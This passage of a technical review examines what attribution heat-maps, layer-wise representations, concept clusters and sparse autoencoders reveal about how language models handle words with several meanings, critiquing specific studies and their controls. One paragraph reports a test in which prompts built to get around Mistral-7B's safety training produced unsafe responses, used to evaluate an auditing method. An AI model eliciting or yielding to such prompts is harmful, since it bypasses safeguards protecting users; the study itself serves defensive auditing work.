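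DeltaTrace can treat the reasoning as part of the response it explains, so the scores no longer split credit between the prompt and the reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace in tasks that hide facts in a long document, though FlashTrace did better on some deletion tests. Both methods need the model's weights. DeltaTrace keeps the original reasoning word for word, so its scores show how the prompt made that particular text more or less likely, even though the model might have written different reasoning without the word "unpredictable".

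## What can a score show about a word with several meanings?

In the invented function of the last section, whether "unpredictable" raised or lowered the output depended on the noun. A language model also has to use context to interpret a word, which it does with vectors. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, describe software for studying what they call bridge forms, which are written words that recur across domains with a different sense in each. Their example is "current", as in electric current, current account and ocean current. Every occurrence starts from the same input vector, apart from information about position, so any difference between domains in a later layer must come from the surrounding words. The manual reports no results, but this conclusion follows from how the model is built.

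### How the layers separate the senses

In BERT, the word "unpredictable" goes through the following steps:

1. The model adds information about the word's position to its input vector.
2. In the first layer, each attention head compares this vector with the vectors at the other positions and assigns each position a weight.
3. The layer adds up transformed copies of the vectors according to these weights, then adds the sum to the vector that was already at the position. The original word therefore remains part of the mixture.
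4. A small network processes the result, and the next layer repeats the procedure on vectors that are already mixtures.
5. After the last layer, a classifier usually computes its output from the vector of a special token at the start of the text.

Leaving out the normalisation and the small network, one layer computes

new hᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · f(hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the vector at position i, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f is the transformation. If "steering" has a large weight, the vector at "unpredictable" moves in a different direction than it would beside "plot".

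A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 works the same way, except that j covers only position i and the positions before it. In "unpredictable steering", the vector at the adjective cannot contain information from the noun, because the noun comes later. The model can combine the two words only from the position of "steering" onward, so a word's own position can be the wrong place to look for its sense.

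### Why the score does not identify the sense

Gradient times input multiplies the word's input vector x by the gradient g. The vector x is the same in both phrases if the word has the same position, so any difference between the scores comes from the gradient:

score(film) − score(car) = x · (g(film) − g(car))

The gradient depends on the context because the chain rule carries it back through every layer:

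g = Σₖ (∂hₖ/∂x)ᵀ · ∂F/∂hₖ

Here hₖ is the vector at position k in a later layer. The first factor describes how the word affects that vector, and the second describes how the vector affects the output. Both can change when "plot" becomes "steering", so the word's score can change in size and sign.

However, the score reduces the whole gradient to one number. Suppose vectors have only two dimensions and x is (1, 1). A gradient of (0.6, −0.2) gives a score of 0.4, and so does a gradient of (−0.2, 0.6). The model could be using the word in two quite different ways, and the heat-map would look the same. BERT-base has 768 dimensions per vector, so far more gradients can give the same score.

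The score can also change while the sense stays the same. In "hardly an unpredictable plot", the adjective still means "full of surprises", but it may now lower the logit for "positive". A change of sign or an unchanged score is therefore only weak evidence about whether the model switched senses. Occlusion and Shapley values have the same limitation because they also return one number per word.

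### Scoring a deeper layer instead

One response is to score the vectors in which the senses have already separated. The formula is the same, with the input vector replaced by the vector in layer ℓ:

scoreᵢ(ℓ) = hᵢ(ℓ) · ∂F/∂hᵢ(ℓ)

*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) computes gradient scores on BERT's internal vectors layer by layer. As with attention scores, it is hard to decide what such a score belongs to. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) describes these vectors as corresponding to "(the contexts of) input tokens", so a score may reflect a token's context as well as the token itself. For example, a high score at the position of "unpredictable" in layer 8 could reflect the adjective, the noun it modifies or the combination.

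The last layer is the extreme case. If the classifier uses only the special token's vector, no other last-layer vector can affect the output, so "unpredictable" gets a score of exactly zero there. By then the special token's vector contains whatever the model has extracted from the text, but a score for that token cannot be shown as a highlight on any word.

Estimates of how quickly words mix depend on the measure used. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used 408 short texts to calculate how sensitive each internal vector of BERT-base is to each input token. They converted the sensitivities into shares that add up to one. A token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the token at that position in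 30% of cases.

Yet Brunner and colleagues could match 93% of last-layer vectors to the right input token with a trained linear map. They only had to pick the token out of its own text, which averaged 58 tokens, so the task was much easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. Still, the result shows that a vector can carry a clear trace of "unpredictable" even when it is mostly sensitive to other words. Nearby words contributed most on average, which suits an adjective whose meaning depends on the next noun.

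Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, found much less mixing within a single layer. They split the output of each attention block into a part from the word's own vector and a part from its context, and measured the length of each. The context part made up 18.8% of the combined length on average in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base. Attention weights alone would give about 97% and 96%, because they leave out the original vector that the layer adds back in.

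These results conflict less than they seem, because small amounts of mixing accumulate across layers. If each of 12 layers kept 81% of a word's own contribution, only about 8% would be left at the end, which is close to Brunner and colleagues' figure. But this calculation is rough, and the two methods clearly disagree about the early layers, where Brunner and colleagues put the word's own share below a third after one layer. Kobayashi and colleagues also left out the small network in each layer.

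*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes that network. Its method, Value Zeroing, removes what one token passes on to the others within a layer, without changing the attention weights, and measures how far each output vector moves. The paper tested it on sentences in which one known word determines the right answer, such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where the plural "pictures" requires "do". Value Zeroing indicated that BERT used these cue words, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues' measure suggested that it could not. Raw attention weights highlighted the cue words less well than random scores did. The paper also argues that gradients are unsuitable for analysing single layers because they measure sensitivity and ignore the input vector, which is a reason to treat Brunner and colleagues' percentages with caution.

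### Tracing the mixture back to the words

If the mixing in each layer is known, multiplying the layers together gives each input word's share of a last-layer vector:

R = C(L) · C(L−1) · … · C(1)

Each matrix C lists how much every position contributes to every other position in one layer. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, used such matrices to build an attribution method called ALTI. For a sentiment classifier, they take the row of R for the special token. On film-review sentences with BERT, ALTI scored 0.317 on comprehensiveness, against 0.223 for the better of two versions of Integrated Gradients.

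ALTI's scores belong to words and account for the mixing, but they do not show the direction of a word's effect. The method stops before the classifier's output layer, so it cannot produce separate explanations for "positive" and "negative", as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. Its contributions are also never negative. ALTI could highlight "unpredictable" identically in a film review and a car review, showing only that the word made up a large part of the final vector in both.

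Another option is to score the input words for their effect on an internal vector instead of the model's final output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this for parts of a model's internal vectors, using Integrated Gradients with ten steps. Such scores could in principle show that "steering" determined which sense formed at a given position, but the paper found them usually too concentrated on the most recent token and advises caution in using them.

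### Where three left-to-right models separate senses

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) follows ambiguous words through every layer of GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters, 12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers), without fine-tuning any of them.

The test words were homonyms such as "bank" and polysemes that have gained a newer sense ("concept drift"), such as "mouse" and "cloud". Each word appeared in two sentences, for example "The dark cloud brings heavy rain" and "The data cloud stores my photos". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. They kept only pairs for which a model's next-token predictions differed clearly between the two sentences, which left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs per model.

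In the first experiment, Scott and colleagues compared the word's two vectors in each layer in two ways. They measured the cosine distance between the vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. They also compared the next-token predictions that each vector would produce if the model stopped at that layer, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions.

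In a second experiment, they copied the vector from one sentence into the other at the same position and layer, and let the model continue. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from. The word had to be at the same position in both sentences, so only 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 polyseme pairs could be used. The table gives the results for homonyms in early, middle and late layers.

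| Model | Distance between the vectors | Difference in predictions | Matching tokens after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 2.1, 10.7, 16.5 | 34%, 77–79%, 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 | 28–34%, 73–78%, 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 | 23–24%, 66–69%, 95% |

The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two. The differences in predictions are KL values for GPT-2 and ranks from 0 to 1 for the others, because some of their KL values were infinite. In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions kept diverging. Polysemes followed the same pattern. In Qwen, however, the distance rose again in the last layer.

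Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still carry the distinction, in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. The swaps support this, although the method partly guarantees the late-layer result. After the last layer, the next-token prediction at a position depends only on the vector there, so replacing the vector must replace the prediction. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative because later layers could still have used the rest of the sentence to correct the swapped vector, and mostly they did not.

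In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the output of one layer at a time to zero. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all the distance between the vectors. In Llama, zeroing a layer never removed more than about 15% of the distance, yet the difference in predictions almost disappeared whichever layer was zeroed. The models therefore seem to depend on different layers, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

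Reading these distances as distances between senses has two problems. The first is the control, which compared words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22 for these words and 0.55 for homonyms, so word order cannot explain the result. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the homonym sentences mostly do not. A fairer control would use "bank" in its financial sense in two unrelated sentences.

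The second problem is that some clues come after the ambiguous word. One homonym pair is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". A left-to-right model has processed the same four words by the time it gets to "pen", so its vectors at that position are identical in every layer, and swapping them would change nothing. The same applies to an example given for the swap experiment, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Many other pairs put the clue first, as in "The glass pitcher" and "The best pitcher", so the overall pattern may well hold, but the averages also include cases where the clue had not yet appeared.

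### What this implies for the choice of layer

The consequences for attribution are inference, because Scott and colleagues did not test any attribution method. If their pattern holds, comparing a highlighted word's last-layer vectors by cosine similarity could suggest that the model treats two senses alike when its predictions clearly separate them. Comparing middle-layer vectors would be better. Input gradients avoid this weakness because they pass back through the late layers and reflect any difference that affects the output, however small the angle between the vectors, though they still reduce that difference to one number per word.

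The best layer probably has to be found separately for each model. Marques and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 in which word meaning was clearest around layers 6 to 8 of 32, and add that later layers are typically more informative in models that read in both directions, like BERT. This fits the result for the BERT-type classifier in the first section, where the last layer's cluster matched the word's use best. Fine-tuning may also matter, since it trains the last layers to separate classes. In a sentiment classifier, those layers could separate praise from complaint without otherwise separating the senses of "unpredictable".

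### How readers fill in the missing sense

A person who sees a highlighted word usually understands it in one particular sense, whether or not the model used that sense. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, using research on how people explain each other's actions. People look for what influenced someone, how that person understood those influences, and what would have happened otherwise. For text, an attribution supplies only the influences, so readers guess the rest.

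In the paper's self-driving car example, debris on the camera makes the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and the car crashes. An attribution that highlighted the sign would be correct, but it would not reveal the misreading. Similarly, if an explanation for the positive review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" highlights "Mexican", one reader may think the classifier responded to a country and expect "Indian" to change the result. Another may think it responded to a type of food and expect "fish" to change the result. Either reader may discover a mistake only when the model does something unexpected. The paper recommends letting people try such changes themselves.

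This argument is conceptual, and the paper includes no user experiment. In the available user studies, participants judged how important a word was to the model, not which sense of the word they thought the model had used. The studies show, however, that people's own reading of the text affects how they interpret a heat-map.

Schuff showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with words highlighted at random colour strengths, and asked them to rate how important one word per sentence was "to the model" from 1 to 7. Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, but people also rated words with strong positive or negative sentiment higher. Since the colours were random, this effect can only have come from the readers, who apparently confused a word's importance to the model with its importance to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why punctuation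 would matter. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell.

The sentiment effect was small and is less certain than the effect of length. The F value, which reflects how clearly a factor shows up in the data, was 729 for colour, 4.2 for word length and 1.6 for sentiment. A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, again found an effect of length but did not test sentiment. Words in capitals were rated 1.91 points higher on the underlying continuous scale that the analysis fits to the seven answer options. A third study, which used real Integrated Gradients scores and collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people, again found an effect of length, but none of sentiment. Bar charts removed the effect of length but improved little else.

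The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked the same question about 150 Wikipedia sentences. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores for a BART model presented as a fact-checker. With random scores, a strongly coloured word could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a common phrase, like "New York". If they did not, a strongly coloured neighbour on either side made the word seem less important. These effects were also small, with F values of 1.5 or less, compared with 581 for the word's own colour. With SHAP scores, neighbours still had an effect, but within phrases it came from the word on the right.

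In "unpredictable steering", a strong highlight on "unpredictable" could make "steering" seem more or less important, depending on whether readers see the two words as a unit. Readers need "steering" to work out which sense of "unpredictable" applies, so those who overlook its highlight have less reason to question the sense that first came to mind.

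## How are highlighted words tied to concepts?

When readers decide which sense of a highlighted word is relevant, they usually also decide which concept the model used. Someone who sees "unpredictable" highlighted in a positive film review will probably conclude that the classifier recognised praise. This conclusion assumes that the word affected the prediction, that the model represents praise internally and uses that representation, and that the word had its effect through it.

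To check all of this, an experimenter could remove "unpredictable" and see whether the positive logit falls, then suppress the representation of praise and see whether the logit falls again. The last step would be to remove the word while holding the representation of praise at its original value. This should have no effect if the word affects the logit only through that representation. Most of the studies below tested either the word or the concept in this way and assumed the connection between them.

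### Making the concept the predicted label

The simplest way to tie words to a concept is to train a model to predict the concept and then collect the words that score highly for it. Aghababaei took this approach for agency, applying Integrated Gradients (IG) to BERTAgent, which its developers had trained on text generated from existing agency dictionaries. A new dictionary built from its high-scoring words may therefore partly reproduce the old ones.

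To choose an attribution method, the study removed the top-scored words from tweets, film reviews and personal stories and measured how far BERTAgent's output moved. IG from a zero baseline with 300 steps gave the best balance of quality and computing time. Sequential IG took about ten times as long and improved comprehensiveness only for texts of up to ten tokens. The mask token, which had worked well as a baseline in Enguehard's tests, was the worst of four baselines here. The deletion tests measured only how much the words influenced BERTAgent.

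Three psychologists rated how much of the agentic language in 200 texts the highlights covered and how much was highlighted wrongly. The highlights covered most of it, with false alarms in about 20% of the texts. They were less reliable in longer texts and in texts with weaker agency. Two of the psychologists agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.66 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), but kappa between either of them and the third was only 0.21 to 0.30.

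The psychologists saw processed scores. The researchers had set a word's score to zero if its sign conflicted with the overall prediction, merged the scores of grammatically connected words such as "not" and "lazy", and hidden scores below the average. They also dropped 22 texts because at least one psychologist thought BERTAgent had confused high and low agency. These choices make the display easier to read but remove many of the cases in which the model and the psychologists would have disagreed. The ratings therefore measure how plausible the processed highlights were, and are weaker evidence about the faithfulness of the original scores.

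### Word lists from a deliberately overfitted model

Few psychological concepts have a large labelled dataset like the one behind BERTAgent. For smaller datasets, Aghababaei proposes deliberately overfitting the model, which developers normally try to avoid. The study fine-tuned RoBERTa on 336 real or invented stories about verbal aggression against women, with no test set, until the model classified every story correctly. This took about 20 passes through the data. The study then used IG to list the 20 top-scoring words for each class. The reasoning is that a model that fits the data perfectly must have captured whatever separates the classes.

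Many of the highlighted words fit their labels. The list for aggressors who were acquaintances includes "employer", "boss" and "supervisor", and the list for high shame includes "mortify" and "humiliate". But "pizza" appears in the lists for five of the six labels: the aggressor's relationship to the victim, shame, fear, objectification and self-objectification. Pizza probably featured in a few stories, and the model used the word to recognise them. Overfitting makes this more likely, because a model can reach perfect accuracy by memorising one unusual word per story. One class, for aggression by a man and a woman together, contained only five stories.

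The study did not remove the listed words to see whether the predictions changed, or try the lists on new stories.

### Stable keywords can still merge senses

Retraining the model many times can filter out some of these accidents. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, did this with XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and 38,760 web texts from eight genres. Their procedure has three steps:

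1. Fine-tune the model on a random 67% of the texts and compute IG scores for the rest.
2. Keep the 20 top-scoring words from each correctly classified text, and average each word's scores within each genre.
3. Repeat this 100 times, and keep the words that were selected in more than 60% of the runs and occur in more than five texts.

The top keywords for interactive discussion were "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer". On average, 82 of a genre's top 100 keywords were not in any other genre's top 100. Spoken text, which the models had barely learned to recognise, had no sufficiently stable keywords.

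The top keyword for the opinion label was "psalms", selected in 94% of the runs. A mention of psalms is hardly a general sign of opinion, so the corpus presumably contains many religious texts with that label. Retraining can remove associations that arise by chance in one run, but not those found throughout the corpus, because every run draws on the same texts.

Averaging also hides differences in meaning. The average score of word w for class c is

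s̄(w, c) = (1/n) Σ s(w, d, c)

where the sum runs over the n texts d that contribute a score for the word. The formula groups scores by spelling. If a share p of the occurrences have sense A and the rest have sense B, it becomes

s̄ = p · s̄(A) + (1 − p) · s̄(B)

Suppose "unpredictable" has an average score of +0.5 for the positive logit in film reviews and −0.5 in car reviews. If 80% of its occurrences are in film reviews, its overall average is +0.3, and it enters the list of positive words. If its occurrences are evenly split, the average is zero and the word is left off the list, even though it mattered in every review.

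Rönnqvist and colleagues average scores only within a class and keep only the top-scoring words, so the opposite scores would not cancel. But "unpredictable" could appear as a keyword for both positive and negative reviews, and neither list would show that the word was used differently. Two senses of a word can also merge within one class. Aghababaei lists "charge" as a keyword for female aggressors and treats it as a verb, but the "charge" in a story about "the nurse in charge" would count toward the same entry. Keeping separate averages for each domain would avoid some of these problems.

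In this whole approach, the connection between word and concept comes from the label, and neither study tested it by intervention.

### Taking concepts from an outside resource

An outside resource can supply the concepts when there is no classifier for them. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, use ConceptNet, a graph of more than 8 million terms and 21 million links between them. Their method, ConceptX, explains a chatbot's whole response:

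1. A parser picks out the content words in the prompt. ConceptX looks them up in ConceptNet and ranks them by their number of links, though it typically keeps them all.
2. It creates many versions of the prompt, keeping a different random selection of content words each time. It deletes the other content words, or replaces them with antonyms or with neutral words suggested by GPT-4o mini. The function words, such as "the" and "is", always stay.
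3. The chatbot responds to each version, and ConceptX measures how similar the response is to a target text.
4. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average similarity when it is absent.

The similarity in the third step is

v(S) = cos(E(f(S)), E(t))

where S is the set of words kept, f(S) is the response, t is the target and E is a separate model that turns a text into a vector. The target can be the chatbot's original response, another reference text, or an "aspect" such as "harmful". Measuring similarity in meaning allows for paraphrases, which methods based on the probability of exact tokens would treat as changes.

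A "concept" in ConceptX is a content word with an entry in ConceptNet. The number of links measures how well connected that entry is, not what the word means in a particular prompt. "Unpredictable" has the same number of links in "unpredictable plot" as in "unpredictable steering". An ambiguous word may rank higher because each of its senses adds links. The paper also describes the first step inconsistently. It counts adjectives as content words but omits them from the list of word classes that the parser retrieves, which would exclude "unpredictable".

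Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. One test used 240 instructions that end with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and tend to prompt stereotyped responses. ConceptX ranked "woman" or "man" among the top two words in more than half of the cases. TokenSHAP, a Shapley-based method that scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%. Part of this gap arises because ConceptX does not score "you", "are" or "a", which leaves fewer words to rank.

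In a second test, Amara and colleagues removed the top-scored word from film-review sentences and measured how much the predicted sentiment changed. For Mistral, the probability changed by 0.253 with the best version of ConceptX, 0.236 with TokenSHAP and 0.133 with a randomly chosen word. For Gemma, TokenSHAP did better, with 0.333 against 0.297 for ConceptX. They attribute this to Gemma's reliance on words like "not", which ConceptX ignores. But a separate RoBERTa classifier measured the change in sentiment, so these numbers measure how much the chosen word mattered to RoBERTa and are only indirect evidence about Mistral or Gemma.

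The test on harmful prompts is more direct. Mistral-7B gave unsafe responses to 46.3% of a set of prompts designed to get around its safety training. Removing the word that ConceptX scored highest lowered the rate to 24.2%, compared with 31.2% for TokenSHAP's choice and 38.3% for a random word. Removing the word that GPT-4o mini named as responsible worked slightly better than ConceptX, at 23.3%.

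This shows that ConceptX can find words that affect the response, but not that the chatbot understands them as ConceptNet does. Checking that would require a different kind of replacement, because ConceptX's antonyms and neutral words change the meaning without showing which meaning was there before. For example, one could replace "unpredictable" first with "surprising" and then with "unreliable". If only "unreliable" changes the response, the chatbot probably used the film-review sense.

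*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses a language model as the outside resource and intervenes on concepts instead of words. Its framework, UnCLE, prompts a model to list the concepts in a text, such as the aspects of a film that a professional reviewer would notice. A second model then rewrites the text many times, with different concepts present or absent. UnCLE runs the classifier on the rewritten texts and fits an explanation with a method such as LIME. The coefficients belong to concepts, so UnCLE can score praise for the plot even if it is spread over several words.

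The rewriting model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the requested combination of concepts in 97.7% of cases for film reviews and 94.7% for news articles. In both tests, GPT-4o extracted the concepts and checked the results, so any misunderstanding of a concept could have affected both steps. It checked only whether each concept was present or absent, but a rewrite that removes praise for the plot may also change the length, the style or other words that influence the classifier. UnCLE therefore tests whether a concept matters to the prediction, but does not identify which word conveyed that concept.

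### Clustering the model's own vectors

An outside resource gives a word the same meanings whichever model is being explained. LACOAT looks for concepts in the model itself by comparing a word's contextual representation with those of words in the training data. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* introduces the method with the word "trump", which can be a verb, a surname or part of a building's name. The representations of these uses fall into different clusters, and the cluster that matches a new occurrence is meant to show which use the model's representation reflects.

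LACOAT works separately on each layer:

1. **Find the clusters.** It collects the contextual representations of words in the training data, leaving out words that occur fewer than five times and taking up to 20 random occurrences of each of the others. It then repeatedly merges the groups that are closest together until a fixed number remain, 400 for sentiment and 600 for part-of-speech tagging. Each remaining group is a latent concept.
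2. **Choose the important words.** It computes IG scores for the text to be explained, with a zero baseline and 500 steps, and takes the top tokens that together make up 50% of the total attribution.
3. **Match words to clusters.** A logistic regression, trained on the clustered vectors, assigns each chosen word's vector to a cluster.
4. **Describe the clusters.** ChatGPT receives the text and examples from the cluster, and describes what they have in common.

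For example, if five words have scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the top two make up 55% of the total and go on to the third step.

The matching step has a weakness on text from a new domain, because logistic regression always chooses an existing cluster, even if none fits. If the training data contain only film reviews, "unpredictable" in a sentence about steering will be assigned to a film-review cluster. This could correctly show that the model treats the word as it would in a film review, or the cluster could just be the least bad match.

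Matching also becomes harder in later layers. On held-out vectors from a BERT sentiment classifier, the regression predicted the right cluster 100% of the time in layer 0 and 68% of the time in layer 12. In layer 12, the right cluster was among its top five predictions 94% of the time, which suggests that the clusters there lie close together. "Right" here means the cluster assigned by the clustering step, so these results do not show that the clusters correspond to real distinctions in the model.

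Two models can also group the same word differently. In one part-of-speech tagging example, XLM-R and RoBERTa were trained on the same data and gave a word the same correct label. XLM-R had placed the word in a large cluster with many finance and economics terms, while RoBERTa had placed it in a small one made up mostly of units of measurement, so a single dictionary entry could not have described both.

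In the last layer, LACOAT explains sentiment predictions with sentences instead of words. The special token at the start of the text has the highest attribution in that layer, and its cluster contains the special tokens of other texts. LACOAT shows a sample of those texts, which for a positive film review might be other reviews that praise the acting. These explanations don't show how the model used any particular word. The clusters in the middle layers do contain words, so they could show how the model treated "unpredictable".

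### What people made of the clusters

Four annotators assessed LACOAT's explanations for 50 predictions, 22 of them wrong. They found the cluster relevant to the text in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's descriptions helped in only 17 cases, made little difference in 29 and hindered understanding in 4. Just one of the 22 descriptions for wrong predictions helped.

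The descriptions can also be wrong. In one sentence, BERT labelled the adjective "deputy" as a noun. The matching cluster contained both nouns and adjectives, which was a useful hint about the error, but ChatGPT described all the words as nouns. The researchers also chose not to tell ChatGPT the predicted label, because when they did, it connected the text, the cluster and the label whether or not the label was right.

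In a separate comparison on 100 texts, the annotators' combined ratings placed LACOAT tied with or above both IG and another concept-based method in 89% of cases. However, the annotators saw results from three layers for LACOAT and only one layer for each of the other methods. Both evaluations are evidence of plausibility only.

### Removing a cluster from the prediction

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* also includes an intervention. The researchers took the vector of RoBERTa's special token in the last layer, h, and subtracted the average vector of the most important cluster, μ:

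h′ = h − μ

They then let the output layer make its prediction from h′. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| Inference between two sentences (MNLI) | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

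The cluster vectors had a much larger effect than the random ones. The researchers conclude that the clusters are crucial to the model's decisions, and suggest that the effect on MNLI was smaller because the task draws on several concepts at once.

However, the random vectors are a weak control. In the last layer of the sentiment model, 380 of the 400 clusters consisted almost entirely of tokens from texts of a single class. Subtracting the average of a "positive" cluster therefore removes what positive texts have in common, along with anything specific to the cluster. A random vector is unlikely to point in the same direction as this average. A better control would subtract the average of another cluster of the same class. If subtracting a cluster about acting changed the same predictions as subtracting one about plot, the experiment would have shown only that the model uses the class "positive".

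The large effects may have an even simpler explanation. If h is close to μ, subtracting one from the other leaves a vector near zero, and the output layer will give nearly the same answer for every text. With two equally common classes, that would change about half of the predictions, which is close to the 44% and 46% in the table. The small effect on MNLI fits this explanation less well. Measuring the length of h′ would help settle the question.

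The experiment also provides little evidence about individual words, because it changed the vector for the whole text. Testing whether the model used "unpredictable" as praise would require changing the vector at that word's position in a middle layer, for example by moving it from a cluster of praise to a cluster of complaints. Scott and colleagues swapped vectors between two senses in this way, but without using clusters or attribution scores. LACOAT's claim that a matching cluster shows how the model used a word remains a hypothesis, as its researchers call it.

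One example comes closer to testing a word's effect. BERT misclassified a film review that contained "laughing", apparently as part of "laughing stock". Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" corrected the prediction and changed the matching cluster. The researchers suggest that the model had not learned what "laughing stock" implies. But the word, the cluster and the prediction all changed together, so the example cannot show that the cluster caused the new prediction. Liu and colleagues report that UnCLE, which changes concepts in the text, gives more faithful explanations than LACOAT.

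### Sparse autoencoders and words with several meanings

A cluster puts each vector into a single group, although the vector for "unpredictable" might express surprise, praise and the fact that the word is an adjective. A sparse autoencoder can represent several properties at once. It is a small network that rebuilds a vector x from a few of its many features:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimises

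‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable concept, but neither term measures that.

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half. For each sentence, they found the most active feature at the shared word. A good autoencoder should have the same top feature in both sentences when the sense is the same, and different top features when it changes.

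The word "space" appears in both "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and "The space between his teeth". To see what a feature represents, the researchers calculated which tokens it would make more likely if it fed directly into the model's output. For the astronaut sentence, these included "flight", "gravity" and "shuttle". For the teeth sentence, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", although "shuttle" also ranked sixth.

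The results for "ball" are less convincing. In a sentence about a formal dance, the top feature promoted "oons", "istics" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with a social gathering, but the other tokens complete the words "balloons" and "ballistics", so "park" more likely completes "ballpark". The feature seems to represent the spelling "ball" rather than the dance. In the sentence about sport, the top feature promoted "player" and "handler", which fit the meaning. The pair counts as a success because the top features differ, even though only one represents a meaning of the word.

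The individual measures can also mislead. Specificity is the share of different-sense pairs whose top features differ. An autoencoder whose features activate at random scores extremely well on it, because two random top features rarely match. Specificity should therefore be read with recall, the share of same-sense pairs that have the same top feature. Minegishi and colleagues found that specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers. Within a layer, it was highest for the output of the attention heads, but that output scored worse on F1, which combines recall with precision.

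Autoencoder designs that reconstruct the model's vectors more accurately with the same number of active features did not separate word senses better. The standard activation function had a higher F1 score than two newer ones, JumpReLU and TopK. A developer who chooses an autoencoder only by how accurately it reconstructs vectors could therefore get one that is worse at distinguishing the uses of "unpredictable". Adding features improved accuracy until there were about 64 times as many features as numbers in the original vector.

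The study also found that the autoencoder's features for two senses of a word were further apart, by cosine distance, than GPT-2's own vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-2 struggles to distinguish the meanings. But the autoencoder computes its features from those vectors, so the vectors must already have contained the information, and the autoencoder made the difference easier to see.

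This study shows that some features vary with a word's sense, which is necessary for using them to interpret a highlight. It does not show whether GPT-2 uses those features in its predictions, because the researchers did not change any features to see how the output changed.

### Switching features off in a classifier

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) switched features off in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder on one vector per text, taken from a late layer of a classifier. A small additional classifier is trained to reproduce the original model's predictions from a subset of the features, which pushes the information that matters for the task into that subset. Training also penalises features that are active in more than 10% of texts. For a version of GPT-J trained to sort news articles, the concepts included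 technology corporations and a combination of cybersecurity and spam.

To test a concept, the researchers set its activity to zero, rebuilt the vector without it and ran the rest of the model. They then counted how often the predicted class changed, using only texts in which the concept had been active so as not to penalise rare but important concepts. The table compares their method with a standard sparse autoencoder and an earlier method, HI-Concept, showing averages over four datasets for three of the seven models.

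| Model | Standard autoencoder | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million parameters) | 2.0% | 9.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 9.0% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 16.0% | 17.6% | 7.3% |

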